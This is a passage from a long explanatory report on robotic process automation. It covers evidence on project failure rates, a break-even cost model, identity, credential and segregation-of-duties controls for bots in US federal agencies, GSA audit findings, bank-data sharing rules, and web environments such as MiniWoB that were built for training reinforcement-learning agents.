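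Later publications made the figure seem better established. TechBeacon's *4 robotic process automation project fails to avoid* attributes it to a 2019 study by EY and applies it to all RPA implementations, not just initial ones. *A framework for implementing robotic process automation* gives "up to 50%" and cites an academic paper from 2019. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2025) repeats the 30 to 50% range and attributes RPA failures mainly to technical limitations. Gomez and Castillo (2026), in *A Data-Driven Framework for Identifying and Prioritizing RPA Opportunities in Healthcare Processes*, call it "a persistent finding" and blame the choice of process. All four took the number from earlier publications, so their agreement adds no evidence, and the last two use it to support competing explanations.

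### Few large programmes, many satisfied customers

Deloitte, another consultancy that sells RPA projects, has surveyed companies about automation since the mid-2010s. Its *The robots are ready. Are you?* reports how far the organisations of 424 respondents had got with RPA in 2017. Just over half had started, but 30% had at most investigated it or built a trial with up to five robots. Another 12% had six to ten robots, 8% had 11 to 50, and only 3% had more than 50. A year later, according to Deloitte's *The robots are waiting*, the share with more than 50 robots had grown to 4%.

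The same surveys report very satisfied customers. In 2017, about 90% of respondents said that RPA had met or exceeded their expectations for compliance and accuracy, and 86% said so for productivity. These percentages come from just 32 people whose organisations had already put RPA into full use, so they exclude companies that gave up after a failed pilot. Even in this group, 63% had expected to finish sooner and 37% had expected to spend less. Their projects took 11.5 months on average to pay for themselves, whereas companies still running pilots expected 9.3.

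A company can also be happy with eight bots and have nothing else worth automating. The number of bots is a poor measure of success. Deloitte describes a bank where about 150 bots did the work of at least 400 people, while a competitor with a less well-planned system needed around 500 bots to do the same amount of work. Both would count as large programmes in the survey, although one was far more expensive to run.

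The share of large programmes later grew, but it is unclear by how much. ITPro's *Almost three-quarters of businesses now use automation technologies* gives Deloitte's figure for 2019 as 8%, and Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence* (2020) puts it at 13%. But by then Deloitte was counting automations instead of robots, and one robot can run several automations. The 2021–22 edition reports only that the number had doubled since 2018. That suggests about 8%, which would be a fall from 2020.

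Many of the satisfied companies had not worked out whether they were saving money. In 2020, 36% of those with more than ten automations had never calculated a payback period. In the 2021–22 survey, over half of all respondents had not calculated their cost reduction.

Other surveys report a similar mixture of satisfaction and trouble. Pega, which sells RPA alongside software for managing whole processes, polled 509 decision makers at companies using bots. In its *Survey* (2019), 67% found bots more effective than expected, but only 39% of bots went live on schedule, and getting them into production took 18 months on average. Maintenance took more time and resources than expected at 41% of the companies. Some 87% of companies had experienced bot failures, though about half of these described the amount of breakage as small. A later page by Pega misreports the 87% as companies with "substantial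 problems".

Horses for Sources' *With 44% dissatisfaction, it's time to get real about the struggles* reports on a KPMG-supported study of 355 operations leaders. Only 56% described their experience of process automation as positive, the lowest rating of any initiative in the study. McKinsey's *How to avoid the three common execution pitfalls that derail automation programs* estimates that about half of programmes deliver some value and only a handful deliver what their business cases promised. This estimate, like EY's figure, is a consultancy's impression of its own clients.

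There is little academic research to check these claims against. The literature review *Robotic Process Automation* found that publications seldom mention negative effects. Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel also found few studies of the difficulties, and interviewed consultants to learn about them. Wewerka (2020), in *Towards Quantifying the Effects of Robotic Process Automation*, measured the effects of twelve projects in the car industry. The data did not confirm two of the usual promises, that bots finish cases sooner and improve quality. Twelve projects in one industry cannot establish a general failure rate, but these measurements are better evidence than a survey of whether projects met expectations, because managers with low expectations may be satisfied with modest results.

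### A hospital and an invoice department

Wornow and colleagues interviewed business leaders who had run RPA projects and chose two organisations as case studies. They were proposing a language-model-based replacement for RPA, so they had a reason to pick projects that showed RPA's weaknesses. The figures are managers' estimates, not measurements. But the two accounts include costs and staffing that most success stories leave out.

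The first organisation was a hospital that wanted to automate some of its billing work. Developing and deploying the bot took about 18 months and cost tens of thousands of dollars. The hospital and the vendor went back and forth because they had to turn each task into steps that would always hold. The finished bot handled two narrow tasks, for one insurer and one department, and saved about one day's work a week. After the repeated breakages described in the previous section, the hospital had to build an API for it. The hospital was short of staff, so it also paid the vendor to oversee the bot, but its own managers still had to review the output.

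The second was a large company that sells to other businesses and wanted to automate one invoice process. It paid the RPA vendor $150,000 and outside consultants another $100,000, and assigned three full-time employees to connect the bot to its systems. Deployment took more than 12 months. The bot was 60% accurate at first and took another six months to reach 95%. Two full-time employees monitored it, fixing faults, adding new input formats and inspecting the results, and an outside firm reviewed batches of invoices by hand. With the bot, five people could do work that had previously taken 20.

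Both organisations decided against automating more processes with RPA. The hospital's decision is easy to understand, but the other organisation's is less so, because its invoice bot had apparently replaced the work of 15 people. A simple cost model helps explain the difference.

### How many invoices a bot needs

Some of a bot's costs are roughly the same every year, however many cases it handles. Others grow with each case. The following figures for the invoice task are invented but plausible, except that the three-year life is what companies in Pega's survey expected of their bots:

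| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Building the bot | $30,000, spread over three years | $10,000 a year |
| Licence and virtual machine | Flat fee | $8,000 a year |
| Repairs | Five a year, each taking 10 hours at $80 an hour | $4,000 a year |
| Exceptions | 10% of invoices, each taking a clerk 6 minutes | 0.60 minutes per invoice |
| Output review | A clerk checks 5% of the bot's entries, at 2 minutes each | 0.09 minutes per invoice |

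The first three items add up to $22,000 a year. If a clerk takes four minutes to enter an invoice by hand, the bot saves 4 − 0.60 − 0.09 = 3.31 minutes per invoice. At $30 an hour, that is worth about $1.655. The bot breaks even when the savings equal the fixed costs:

$22,000 ÷ $1.655 ≈ 13,300 invoices a year

This is about 53 invoices per working day. At that volume the bot saves about 730 hours a year, or 0.4 of a full-time post. EY recommends a minimum saving of 0.5 of a post, and O2 required at least three posts.

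The result depends much more on some assumptions than on others:

| Change in the assumptions | Invoices needed per year |
|---|---|
| None | 13,300 |
| Ten repairs a year instead of five | 15,700 |
| Building the bot costs twice as much | 19,300 |
| A clerk checks every entry the bot makes | 27,500 |
| 40% of invoices are exceptions | 28,600 |
| 40% are exceptions, and a clerk checks every other entry | 110,000 |

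Doubling the number of repairs raises the break-even volume by less than a fifth, because a busy bot spreads their cost over thousands of invoices. Exceptions and reviews reduce the saving on every invoice, however many the bot processes. Computing costs little. The scripted bot that Schulz and colleagues tested used three cents' worth of cloud infrastructure per report. At that rate, 13,300 invoices would cost about $400.

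The model also shows why using a system with 60% accuracy would take longer than typing every invoice by hand. If four entries in ten are wrong and nothing distinguishes them from the correct ones, a clerk has to spend two minutes checking every invoice and six minutes correcting each wrong one, an average of 4.4 minutes per invoice.

Rare errors can matter as much if they are expensive, as they were at the company in the second case study. Even if a wrong invoice costs only $10,000, one extra undetected error in about 6,000 invoices cancels the bot's saving, before counting fixed costs. Two full-time monitors are therefore a reasonable precaution.

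At the same wages and a working year of 1,875 hours, the hospital's 0.2 of a post is worth about $11,000 a year. If its bot cost $30,000 to build and lasted three years, the building cost was $10,000 a year. That would leave about $1,000 a year for repairs, the API and the vendor's oversight fee, so the bot almost certainly lost money.

The invoice company's 15 posts are worth about $840,000 a year. Its initial costs were $250,000 in fees plus the time of three employees, which would add $450,000 if they worked on the project for a year at the developer's rate of $80 an hour. Once the bot was working well, it would have earned back this $700,000 in about ten months, or nearly a year if the two monitors are not among the five remaining staff. Either way, the project appears to have paid for itself. The company still stopped there because the work had been so painful and only about half of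 the other processes it wanted to automate seemed feasible. A count of failed projects could reasonably include or exclude this project.

All these savings assume that the company spends less on clerks, which it can't easily do when a bot saves only part of a job, such as 0.4 of a clerk's time. EY warns that unless a company reorganises the work, staff "drift off" into other tasks, such as giving customers better service, which may be useful but does not cut the wage bill. Edlich and Sohoni make a similar point about forecasts in *Burned by the bots*: automating 30% of the tasks in most jobs does not reduce costs by 30%, because each person still has the other tasks to do.

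Some proposed bots would cost more than the labor they save. A reader commenting on the Horses for Sources article described a client that wanted a dedicated bot for a month-end task that took one person 12 days a year. At $30 an hour, that labor costs $2,700 a year, about an eighth of the fixed costs in the model.

### Who or what is to blame

People who explain why projects fail tend to blame the problem their own product or service addresses. EY, which advises on managing RPA programmes, blames planning. Pega, which sells software for redesigning processes, describes bots as "band-aids" over bad processes. Wornow and colleagues, who had built a system to replace scripted bots, blame the technology. Each may be right about some projects, but nobody has followed a representative group of projects from the start and compared the causes.

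One argument is that projects fail because companies choose the wrong processes, often picking one because it is painful or because an executive wants it automated. Gomez and Castillo propose scoring hospital processes from 1 to 5 on five criteria instead. They give the most weight to standardization (0.271) and the least to stability (0.115), following the order of importance in earlier research. A process with the lowest mark for stability and top marks for everything else would score about 4.5, well above their pass mark of 3.5, although their separate risk index does account for instability. They tested the method on made-up data, so they have not shown that it reduces failures.

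A project described by McKinsey shows how hard it is to separate a poor choice of process from the limits of the technology. A professional-services firm tried to automate the work of a team of 20, hoping to save 60% of the labour cost. The team turned out to serve hundreds of customers, each with its own requirements, and to use more than five input systems with different formats. The bot's script grew to hundreds of variations and still needed people to step in at several points. The firm abandoned it and had its IT department connect the systems by conventional means. McKinsey attributes the failure to not simplifying the process first, but clerks were already handling those variations. The process was unsuitable only because a script needs a separate rule for each one. EY's statement that failures are no reflection on the technology is therefore misleading, even when the immediate mistake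 was choosing the wrong process.

Weak management explains why companies discover such problems so late. At a global bank that McKinsey describes, the estimate of the value RPA could capture in its first year fell from 80% to 50%, then to 30%, and finally to less than 10% once development had started. The bank could have found most of the obstacles by watching clerks work for a few weeks. SSON's *#dont_blame_the_bots*, a reply to RPA's critics published by a network for shared-services managers, also blames faulty planning and implementation. Its author had heard many companies present their RPA projects at the network's events, and nearly all of them were happy, but companies with failed projects are less likely to volunteer to present.

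Management and technical problems also occur together. The same McKinsey article describes a large financial-services organisation where the best staff spent hours explaining their requirements to project teams, but nobody could tell them how the new tools would fit together or how to train people to use them. The bots also performed badly and disrupted existing work. The staff eventually went back to doing everything by hand, and better training alone might not have prevented that.

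Fragile selectors alone rarely ruin a high-volume project, if the cost model is roughly right. They matter most for small bots such as the hospital's, where a few repairs can use up the year's savings. Their larger cost is indirect, because a company that cannot trust a bot to stop when something has changed has to pay people to check the output, and that cost grows with every case.

Some companies should have changed the process before automating it, or not used a bot at all. Edlich and Sohoni suggest removing unnecessary fields from an application form instead of having a bot copy them into another system. O2 similarly dropped its checks on orders. Gomez and Castillo cite a hospital project that cut 380 minutes from each cycle of an administrative process, but the project both redesigned the process and added a bot, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the bot. In the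 cost model, however, reducing exceptions from 40% to 10% through redesign would more than halve the number of invoices needed to break even.

The hospital and the professional-services firm both ended up building the kind of connection that RPA was supposed to make unnecessary. If they had compared costs at the start, they might have built it first and saved months of work on a bot. But a hospital cannot make an insurer provide an API, and as long as the insurer offers only a website, either a bot or a clerk has to use it.

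## Accounts, passwords and audit trails for bots

During O2's first trial in 2010, the company's security team mistook a fast-working bot for an intruder. The team traced it to Wayne Butterfield, the head of back-office services, who had not told the IT department about the trial. According to Lacity and colleagues, the head of security escorted Butterfield into a private room, and Butterfield nearly lost his job.

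The bot had its own login and password, so the security team could separate its transactions from the clerks'. A clerk's login identifies the person to ask about a wrong amount, but a bot's login doesn't show whether the mistake lies with the developer who wrote the script, the administrator who scheduled it, the manager whose process it runs or the colleague who sent the invoice. Most controls on bots keep track of these people and limit what each can do through the bot.

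The US government has published unusually detailed rules for bot accounts, and audits of how well agencies follow them. In May 2019, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-19-17, *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management*. It requires agencies to keep the digital identities of RPA tools and AI "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed", and to be able to revoke a bot's credentials, meaning its passwords, certificates and other proofs of identity.

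### One account and one owner for each bot

If an invoice bot logs in with a clerk's account, nobody can tell from the accounting system whether the bot or the clerk typed a wrong amount. The company also can't close the account when the clerk leaves, because that would stop the bot. Giving the bot its own account solves both problems.

In practice, bots often share accounts. *Are you securing your digital workforce* (2021), from the General Services Administration (GSA), which advises other federal agencies on RPA, warns that agencies often give bots system or group accounts with excessive privileges. GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021, last updated 2025) explains that this happens because the teams that build bots may lack the ability or authority to get ordinary user accounts for them. Procedures designed for people also fit bots badly. They may ask for the location of the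 user's workstation but have no field for the name of the person in charge of the bot.

GSA's *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2023) gives unattended bots accounts that belong to no person, and lets several automations share an account if they need the same permissions. OPM, the federal personnel agency, is stricter and requires each unattended bot that uses its hiring system to have its own account and government email address. If two scripts share an account, an investigator has to compare the accounting system's timestamps with the orchestrator's to work out which script saved a record.

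Attended bots at GSA run under the login of the worker who starts them. This is reasonable while the worker is watching, but it attributes every keystroke to the worker, including those the developer got wrong.

An account also needs an owner, or the bot may keep running after everybody who understood it has changed jobs. The playbook requires two people for most bots. A sponsor, who must be a government employee, is responsible for the bot's compliance with the rules, and a custodian looks after it day to day. Both must confirm their responsibility every year, or every six months for the most dangerous bots. Under any such rule, people can still sign without checking what the bot now does.

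The playbook decides how strictly to treat a bot by adding up scores for six risk factors. The unattended invoice bot would score as follows:

| Factor | Invoice bot | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Unattended | 10 |
| Data | Ordinary operational data | 5 |
| Networks | Internet and internal network | 10 |
| Effect of its output | Routine internal business | 5 |
| Account | Standard permissions | 10 |
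| Acting on its own insights | No | 0 |
| **Total** | | **40** |

A score of 40 counts as moderate. If some invoices contained personal information, the data score would rise from 5 to 55 and the total to 90, which is high. An attended version of the original bot would score 30, which is low, and the agency could decide not to give it an identity. The scale therefore relies heavily on the clerk noticing mistakes, but a clerk who has watched a bot enter thousands of invoices correctly is unlikely to check the next one closely.

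### Permissions and passwords

Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its task requires. The invoice bot has to search for invoices and save new ones. It doesn't need to delete records or change a supplier's bank details, and if its account lacks those permissions, a mistake in the script can't make it do either.

The easiest way to set up a bot is to copy the permissions of the clerk it replaces, but these usually cover the clerk's other duties as well. Permissions also accumulate, because a missing one stops the bot until somebody adds it, while an unnecessary one causes no visible trouble.

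GSA and its independent auditor, the Office of Inspector General, disagreed about how much damage a bot could do. The auditor's report *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) warns that a bot could delete or overwrite thousands of records before anybody noticed. GSA replied that its controls made this technically impossible, and that a bot could not delete or overwrite data "unless specifically programmed to do so". That exception is large because faulty programming is the main danger.

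An unattended bot also needs a password, but nobody is there to type it. If the developer writes the password into the script, anyone who can open the script or a backup copy can read it. A credential vault is an encrypted store that releases the password only when the bot needs it and records each release. The vault can also rotate the password, or replace it regularly, so that a stolen copy soon stops working. GSA uses a commercial vault for unattended bots, and its playbook calls for a new password at least every 180 days for moderate-risk bots and every 90 days for riskier ones.

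For attended bots, GSA relies on the password store built into Windows. According to its security guide, any program running under the same user's account can read the passwords there. Even a good vault must eventually give the bot the password, so a developer who can edit the script may be able to make the bot type it into a visible box. Anyone who learns the password can log in as the bot, and their actions will be logged as the bot's. For high-risk bots, the playbook reduces this risk by recording the network addresses each bot may work from.

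Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a smart card, which is awkward for bots because they can't physically handle one. The Federal RPA Community of Practice, a network of government RPA teams, noted in its guide *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020) that most RPA platforms did not meet the federal two-factor requirement without additional software. OPM expects bots to have smart-card credentials but considers exceptions. A second factor helps if somebody steals only the password, but much less if an intruder takes over the server that holds both.

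### How two permitted bots can defeat segregation of duties

Segregation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. In the classic example, a person who can add a supplier to the accounts must not also be able to pay suppliers, because someone who could do both could invent a supplier and send it money.

Suppose that a company applies this rule to two bots. The supplier bot reads registration forms from a mailbox and creates the suppliers' records, including their bank details. The invoice bot enters invoices from existing suppliers and, in this version, also pays those below 1,000. A clerk forwards incoming post to both mailboxes. An auditor who reviews the accounts' permissions finds nothing wrong:

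| Account | Can create a supplier | Can pay an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier bot | Yes | No |
| Invoice bot | No | Yes, below 1,000 |
| Clerk | No | No |

The clerk can nevertheless steal money in four steps:

1. The clerk forwards a registration form for an invented company, Northfield Supplies, with the clerk's own bank account number on it.
2. The supplier bot finds that every required box is full and creates the supplier.
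3. The clerk forwards an invoice from Northfield for 950.
4. The invoice bot finds the supplier in the accounts, confirms that the invoice adds up and is not a duplicate, and pays it.

At one invoice a week, this would cost the company 49,400 a year. Both bots followed their scripts, and each account had permission for every action it performed.

When people did this work, the clerk would have had to deceive or recruit two colleagues, either of whom might have asked what Northfield sold. The rule depended on their judgement as well as their separate logins, and the company kept only the logins.

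A better review would also count indirect permissions. Anyone who controls a bot's script, queue or input can use at least some of the bot's permissions, so the clerk's row in the table should contain two yeses. The same is true of a developer who can edit both scripts. It may also be true of a custodian, since GSA expects in its playbook that custodians will have access comparable to their bots', so one person should not look after both bots.

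The company also needs information that the clerk cannot supply. Somebody can call each new supplier on a number that did not come from the form, or the invoice bot can require a matching purchase order created by another employee. Either check would have stopped the payment to Northfield.

### Approving changes and keeping logs

A developer who can change a live script can use all the bot's permissions, for example to replace a supplier's bank details just before a payment. The Federal RPA Community of Practice points out that one person could build, test and operate a bot within days, and recommends dividing the work. A developer writes the script and tests it with a tester. The process owner, who did the task before automation, confirms the results. An administrator with no access to the development system then installs the script on the live system. The process owner requests any later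 changes, and the office that runs the RPA programme approves them.

According to GSA's *RPA Playbook*, before approving a bot an agency may ask for a document recording the process down to individual keystrokes, the approval of each system's owner, and a narrated video of the bot at work. These show what the bot did when it was recorded, so they are of little use if somebody can alter the bot afterwards.

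The pressure to bypass approval is greatest when a bot breaks. With 340 invoices arriving each day, a developer may repair the live script first and ask for permission later. A self-healing selector that saves its own repairs can bypass approval altogether, because it changes which box the bot fills in without anyone submitting a request. To reduce emergencies, the RPA team can arrange for the owners of other systems to give notice of updates, as the community's guide recommends, and test the bots beforehand.

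To investigate a wrong payment, an auditor has to connect several records. The accounting system records the account and the saved values. The orchestrator records which bot handled the item and when. The auditor also needs the version of the script that was running, the name of the person who approved it and the original invoice. The community's guide recommends storing logs centrally and protecting them from tampering. For example, each bot can send its entries immediately to a separate server where the RPA team can read but not change or delete them.

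Early RPA customers told Lacity and colleagues that compliance risks were minimal because the software logged every action. But someone has to read the log, and even a tamper-resistant log preserves the script's errors, such as a "success" recorded for an invoice with the wrong amount.

### Reviewing exceptions and switching bots off

Exceptions give people a chance to notice fraud and faulty scripts, as long as they look for the cause. A clerk with 200 items in the queue may fill in the missing values and send them back without investigating. If the same person corrects exceptions and approves the resulting payments, the queue is another way around segregation of duties. The community's guide recommends that a person approve certain categories of transaction before the bot continues. Organizations commonly require approval above a set amount, but a dishonest supplier can stay below it by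 splitting one invoice into several.

GSA's playbook also requires a way for people to halt a bot immediately and a manual process to use while it is off. But the longer a bot does a task, the greater the risk that employees forget how to do it, according to the community's guide. A company that hasn't entered an invoice by hand for three years may hesitate to switch off a bot it suspects of making mistakes.

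Cancelling a retired bot's schedule leaves its account in place, along with the access that its developers and custodians received to work on it, until somebody removes them.

### What auditors found at GSA

GSA wrote much of the federal advice on bots, but its inspector general found that it had not followed its own rules. In December 2022 the agency had 119 active bots and 24 that it had retired. Its 2020 policy required three kinds of monitoring:

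- Managers were to set up alerts for any bot that read, wrote or moved more data than it should. They never developed the ability to do this.
- Custodians were to review their bots' logs every week. They could not, because nobody had given them access to the logs.
- The RPA programme was to review each bot every year. It did not complete these reviews.

RPA managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023, GSA removed all three requirements from the policy. The inspector general objected that the agency had weakened its controls instead of working out which controls it needed. The managers may have been right that weekly reviews of 119 bots were too much, but that would have been a reason to review the riskiest bots first.

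The auditors also examined the security plans of 16 systems that bots used. None described the bots' access in the way the policy required, and seven did not mention bots. GSA changed this requirement to a suggestion during the audit but later agreed to restore it.

GSA did no better at controlling access to retired bots. The 24 bots had 56 custodians, and GSA had removed only one custodian's access within 14 days. Seven custodians of a bot that handled personal information such as social security numbers kept their access for almost ten months. GSA had not removed access for any of the 13 developers. The director of the programme said its founders had not considered how to retire a bot. GSA argued that it reduced the risk by disabling unneeded bots promptly, and that its policy required only notification within 14 days. But disabling a bot does not remove the developers' own access to the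 systems it used.

The auditors describe exposure to risk, not any actual theft or leak. GSA accepted all seven recommendations but only part of the finding. In April 2026, the GSA Office of Inspector General still listed four recommendations as open, including a full reassessment of the bot policy and a way to enforce it.

An earlier audit, in November 2023, examined GSA's claim that more than 70 bots freed over 240,000 working hours a year. The auditors called this figure inaccurate and unreliable because the agency had not checked the hours with the people who used the bots. The agency also had not tracked what the bots cost. The auditors have since found that GSA corrected both problems, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026).

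The US housing department made a similar mistake. Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023) reports that the department counted 14 bots saving 13,644 hours a year, while its inspector general found seven bots saving 1,015 hours. An agency that miscounts its bots is unlikely to know what all their accounts can do.

### Bots in financial reporting

When a bot enters invoices, its mistakes can reach the published accounts, so financial auditors have to decide how far to trust it. The community's guide tells federal agencies to expect auditors to check whether bots that use financial systems work as designed. It advises agencies to keep documents on key decisions easily accessible for at least a year, and to make sure auditors can trace every bot's data, decisions and actions.

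Automation can make an audit easier. A clerk may apply a rule inconsistently, so auditors test a sample of the clerk's work. Because a program treats identical inputs identically, the standard for auditing internal controls at US-listed companies lets auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control, provided that they confirm the control hasn't changed and the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations are working. If developers can edit live scripts without approval, an earlier test is little evidence that the control still works.

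This reasoning applies better to a calculation inside the accounting system than to a bot, because an unchanged script can still go wrong when a screen changes. An auditor therefore needs evidence about both the script and the application, or an independent check of the output, such as the daily comparison of totals described earlier.

Bots can also carry out checks. In an example from the community's guide, an employee has time to examine 10% of transactions, while a bot might examine them all and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Auditors have to test that bot too, because a faulty rule would make it miss the same kind of error every time.

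### Customers who shared their bank passwords

Consumers have faced the same question of identity. From around 2000, budgeting apps and payment services offered to collect people's bank data or start payments for them. Few banks had a suitable API, so customers gave these services their online banking usernames and passwords, and the services' software logged in as the customer and read the pages. The German payment service Sofort also asked for the one-time code that authorised a transfer.

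A customer who wanted only a chart of monthly spending had to give a service a password that might also open loan records and payment forms. The bank's log showed the same login whether the customer or the service had used it. To cut off one service, the customer had to change the password, which cut off all the others too. Banks objected on security grounds, but they also had an interest in keeping competitors out. In 2016, Germany's competition authority ruled that banks had broken the law by forbidding customers to enter their codes on services such as Sofort.

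The European Union tried to keep these services while stopping providers from impersonating customers. Under its second Payment Services Directive, licensed providers have a right to access a customer's account with the customer's consent, and since September 2019 they have had to identify themselves to the bank with a certificate. Most banks provide an API for this access. The rules still permit scraping when a bank instead lets providers use its customer website, provided they identify themselves. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a replacement that also gives customers a dashboard for viewing and withdrawing permissions. It will take effect only after a transition period, so the 2019 rules still apply in 2026.

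The United States has relied more on private contracts. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have required banks to share data through an interface that does not use the customer's password. The largest banks originally had until April 2026 to comply. Banks sued, the bureau decided to reconsider the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it finished reconsidering it. Large banks had already moved much of this traffic to APIs by agreement with the companies that collect the data, and in 2025 JPMorgan Chase began negotiating fees for access. Where no such agreement exists, an app may still have to ask for the password.

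With an API, the bank can give each app its own revocable permission, limited to certain data. This effectively gives each app a separate identity and least-privilege access, which is much easier to provide when the system's owner cooperates. A company whose bot uses a supplier's website often has only an ordinary user account.

### Who should own the bots

Butterfield later defended running the O2 trial without permission, saying "I'd rather apologize for something I've done than seek permission". He argued that governance could delay new ideas for years. But the lesson Blue Prism took from the trial was to insist on talking to a customer's IT department from the start.

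*The IT Function and Robotic Process Automation* (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015) examined this dispute through interviews and case studies. IT staff suspected that RPA was "shadow IT", software that other departments run without IT's approval, and they asked why a project involving software "developers" was not theirs to manage. Some feared for their jobs. At Leeds Building Society, a British mortgage lender, the in-house developers were slow to cooperate, partly because they thought they could do the work themselves.

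The business departments replied that IT could not get to their requests. Leeds Building Society usually waited nine to 18 months for a new system, but its bots took six to eight weeks. Operations staff also knew the processes and their exceptions. Willcocks and colleagues conclude that operations should lead RPA, but within the company's existing rules for IT security and architecture. They accept that bots built outside those rules can "wreak havoc", and report that at O2 and a large utility, RPA expanded only after IT became properly involved.

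One of the researchers' cases fits this conclusion poorly. At University Hospitals Birmingham, the IT director introduced RPA and the IT department kept control of it for more than eight years. The director still thought that business staff should lead it, and the researchers describe IT's control as temporary. They also say that none of the arrangements they saw made RPA less effective, which suggests that which department runs it matters less than their main recommendation implies. All the cases were successes, and Blue Prism, which sponsored the research, benefits if operations managers can buy its software without waiting for IT.

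The argument that RPA is not really software development is also weak. Allan Surtees, who had worked on RPA at O2 and then at Gazprom Energy, made that argument while saying that a bot needs a design, a documented process, separate development and testing systems, and a test before launch. A department that treats bots as something simpler is likely to skip some of these.

Many organisations manage their bots through a central team. One global financial company in the study put nearly 30 people, mostly RPA developers, in a group between operations and IT. The Federal RPA Community of Practice's *State of Federal RPA Report* (2021) found that 68% of RPA programmes in the US government had centralised management by 2021. A central team can keep a full list of bots and stop employees from secretly building their own, but it can also become a bottleneck like the one that led Butterfield to act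 alone.

Given these controls, the department that runs the process should decide what the bot may do and handle its exceptions, because its staff can recognise a suspicious supplier. IT should issue the accounts, run the vault and install approved scripts, so that the people who want a change cannot make it alone. GSA's experience suggests that somebody outside both groups should check that they are doing this. GSA's RPA managers said they had no authority to update other systems' security plans, the owners of those systems had not updated them either, and nobody corrected this until the inspector general asked to see the plans.

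## Web tasks built for reinforcement learning

Unlike a scripted bot, an agent trained by reinforcement learning begins by acting almost at random. On a real airline's website, it might buy tickets to the wrong cities. Nobody could then reset the site for another attempt, and the airline might redesign the form during training. A person would also have to check whether each booking was correct.

The number of attempts needed makes this impractical. On the eight-step invoice form in the first section, an agent choosing at random would succeed about once in a hundred million episodes. At ten seconds per episode, that many would take a single browser about 32 years. Researchers therefore built web pages that can run in many copies at once, reset after every attempt, vary the task and score the result automatically.

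### Following links through Wikipedia

*End-to-End Goal-Driven Web Navigation* (Nogueira and Cho, 2016) introduced a precursor without forms called WikiNav, built from a copy of English Wikipedia with more than five million pages. The agent receives one, two or four sentences from an article and starts at a page of main topics. On each page it can follow a link or stop. It scores 1 if it stops on a page that contains the sentences and 0 otherwise. A cap on how many links it can explore from each page prevents it from searching everything.

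WikiNav tested reading and planning, since the agent had to guess which topics would lead towards the passage. On the easiest version, with a four-sentence passage at most four links away, the best agent succeeded 46.8% of the time, compared with 14.5% for five human volunteers. This doesn't show that the agent was better at using websites, because it had trained on Wikipedia, the volunteers soon tired of reading article after article, and the task didn't involve filling in forms.

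### The MiniWoB pages

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents do web tasks with a mouse and keyboard. Its best-known part, MiniWoB, is a collection of tiny web pages, each with one kind of task. OpenAI made 80 of them public on its website. The *Environments List* of the Farama Foundation, the nonprofit that now maintains the collection, includes 18 more that the designers had kept back as a hidden test.

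Each page is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, about a sixtieth of the area of an ordinary desktop screen, so a neural network can process the picture with little computation. The instruction appears at the top and the task below it. Some tasks resemble office work, such as logging in, picking a date or forwarding an email. Others are puzzles, such as finding the line that bisects an angle or winning a game of tic-tac-toe.

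In each episode, the page generates names, dates and positions from a number called a random seed. The flight-booking task has more than 1.9 billion variations, so an agent can't solve it by memorising answers.

According to Farama Foundation's *Observation Space*, the agent receives four things at each step:

- the instruction, as text
- the important values in the instruction, already extracted as "fields"
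- a screenshot
- a list of the visible DOM elements, with their text, positions and colours.

The original agent acted as a person would, by clicking at a point or pressing a key. The current version also lets an agent name a DOM element and click it directly.

According to the Farama Foundation's *Reward*, the reward is 0 until the episode ends, and then between −1 and 1. A positive reward shrinks as the timer runs down, and some tasks give partial credit.

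### One episode from instruction to reward

The task `click-test-2` shows two buttons, and Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* works through an episode of it:

1. The training program resets the page, which displays "Click button ONE." above buttons marked ONE and TWO. The timer starts.
2. The agent receives the instruction, the field `target = ONE`, the screenshot and a list of five elements. Element 4 is the button ONE, and element 5 is the button TWO.
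3. The agent acts. If it can click elements, it chooses number 4. If it can only click at points, it has to find the button in the picture and choose a point inside it.
4. The page checks the click and ends the episode. After two seconds the reward for the right button is about 0.8, which implies a limit of ten seconds. The wrong button earns −1.

The demonstration program solves this task with a short loop that looks for the element whose text is "ONE", much as an RPA bot would use a selector. A learned agent starts without that rule and must learn from the rewards that the word in the instruction should match the word on the button.

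Resetting even these small pages reliably can be difficult. The Farama Foundation warns that 25 of the 128 current environments can behave differently when started twice from the same seed. The causes include animations that depend on the clock, and menus and other controls that keep state from the previous episode.

### Recorded airline sites and crowd-written questions

World of Bits also included tasks on copies of real websites. FormWoB used flight-booking forms. For QAWoB, crowdworkers wrote questions and demonstrated how to answer them on real sites. For both, the researchers recorded the traffic between the browser and the site. During training, the agent's browser received the stored replies, so the agent couldn't buy a real ticket and the site stayed the same.

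A recording contains replies only to requests that somebody made during the recording. If a crowdworker looked up one pharmacy's opening hours and the agent clicks on another pharmacy, there may be no page to show. Shi and colleagues therefore call the result an offline "approximation" of the website.

For the flight forms, the instruction is a list of entries such as "Departure City: New York". In Farama Foundation's versions, the agent earns −1 if it leaves a required box empty or navigates away from the page. Otherwise, the reward is the fraction of the listed values it entered correctly. This makes scoring automatic, because nobody has to judge the quality of the flights.

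Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, rebuilt the Alaska Airlines form. They replaced the airline's server with a small program in the page and fixed the date at 1 March 2017, presumably so that the calendar would look the same in every episode. The form has more than 200 elements and takes at least 11 actions to complete. They estimated that a random agent had less than a one in 10²⁰ chance of earning any positive reward, even with partial credit.

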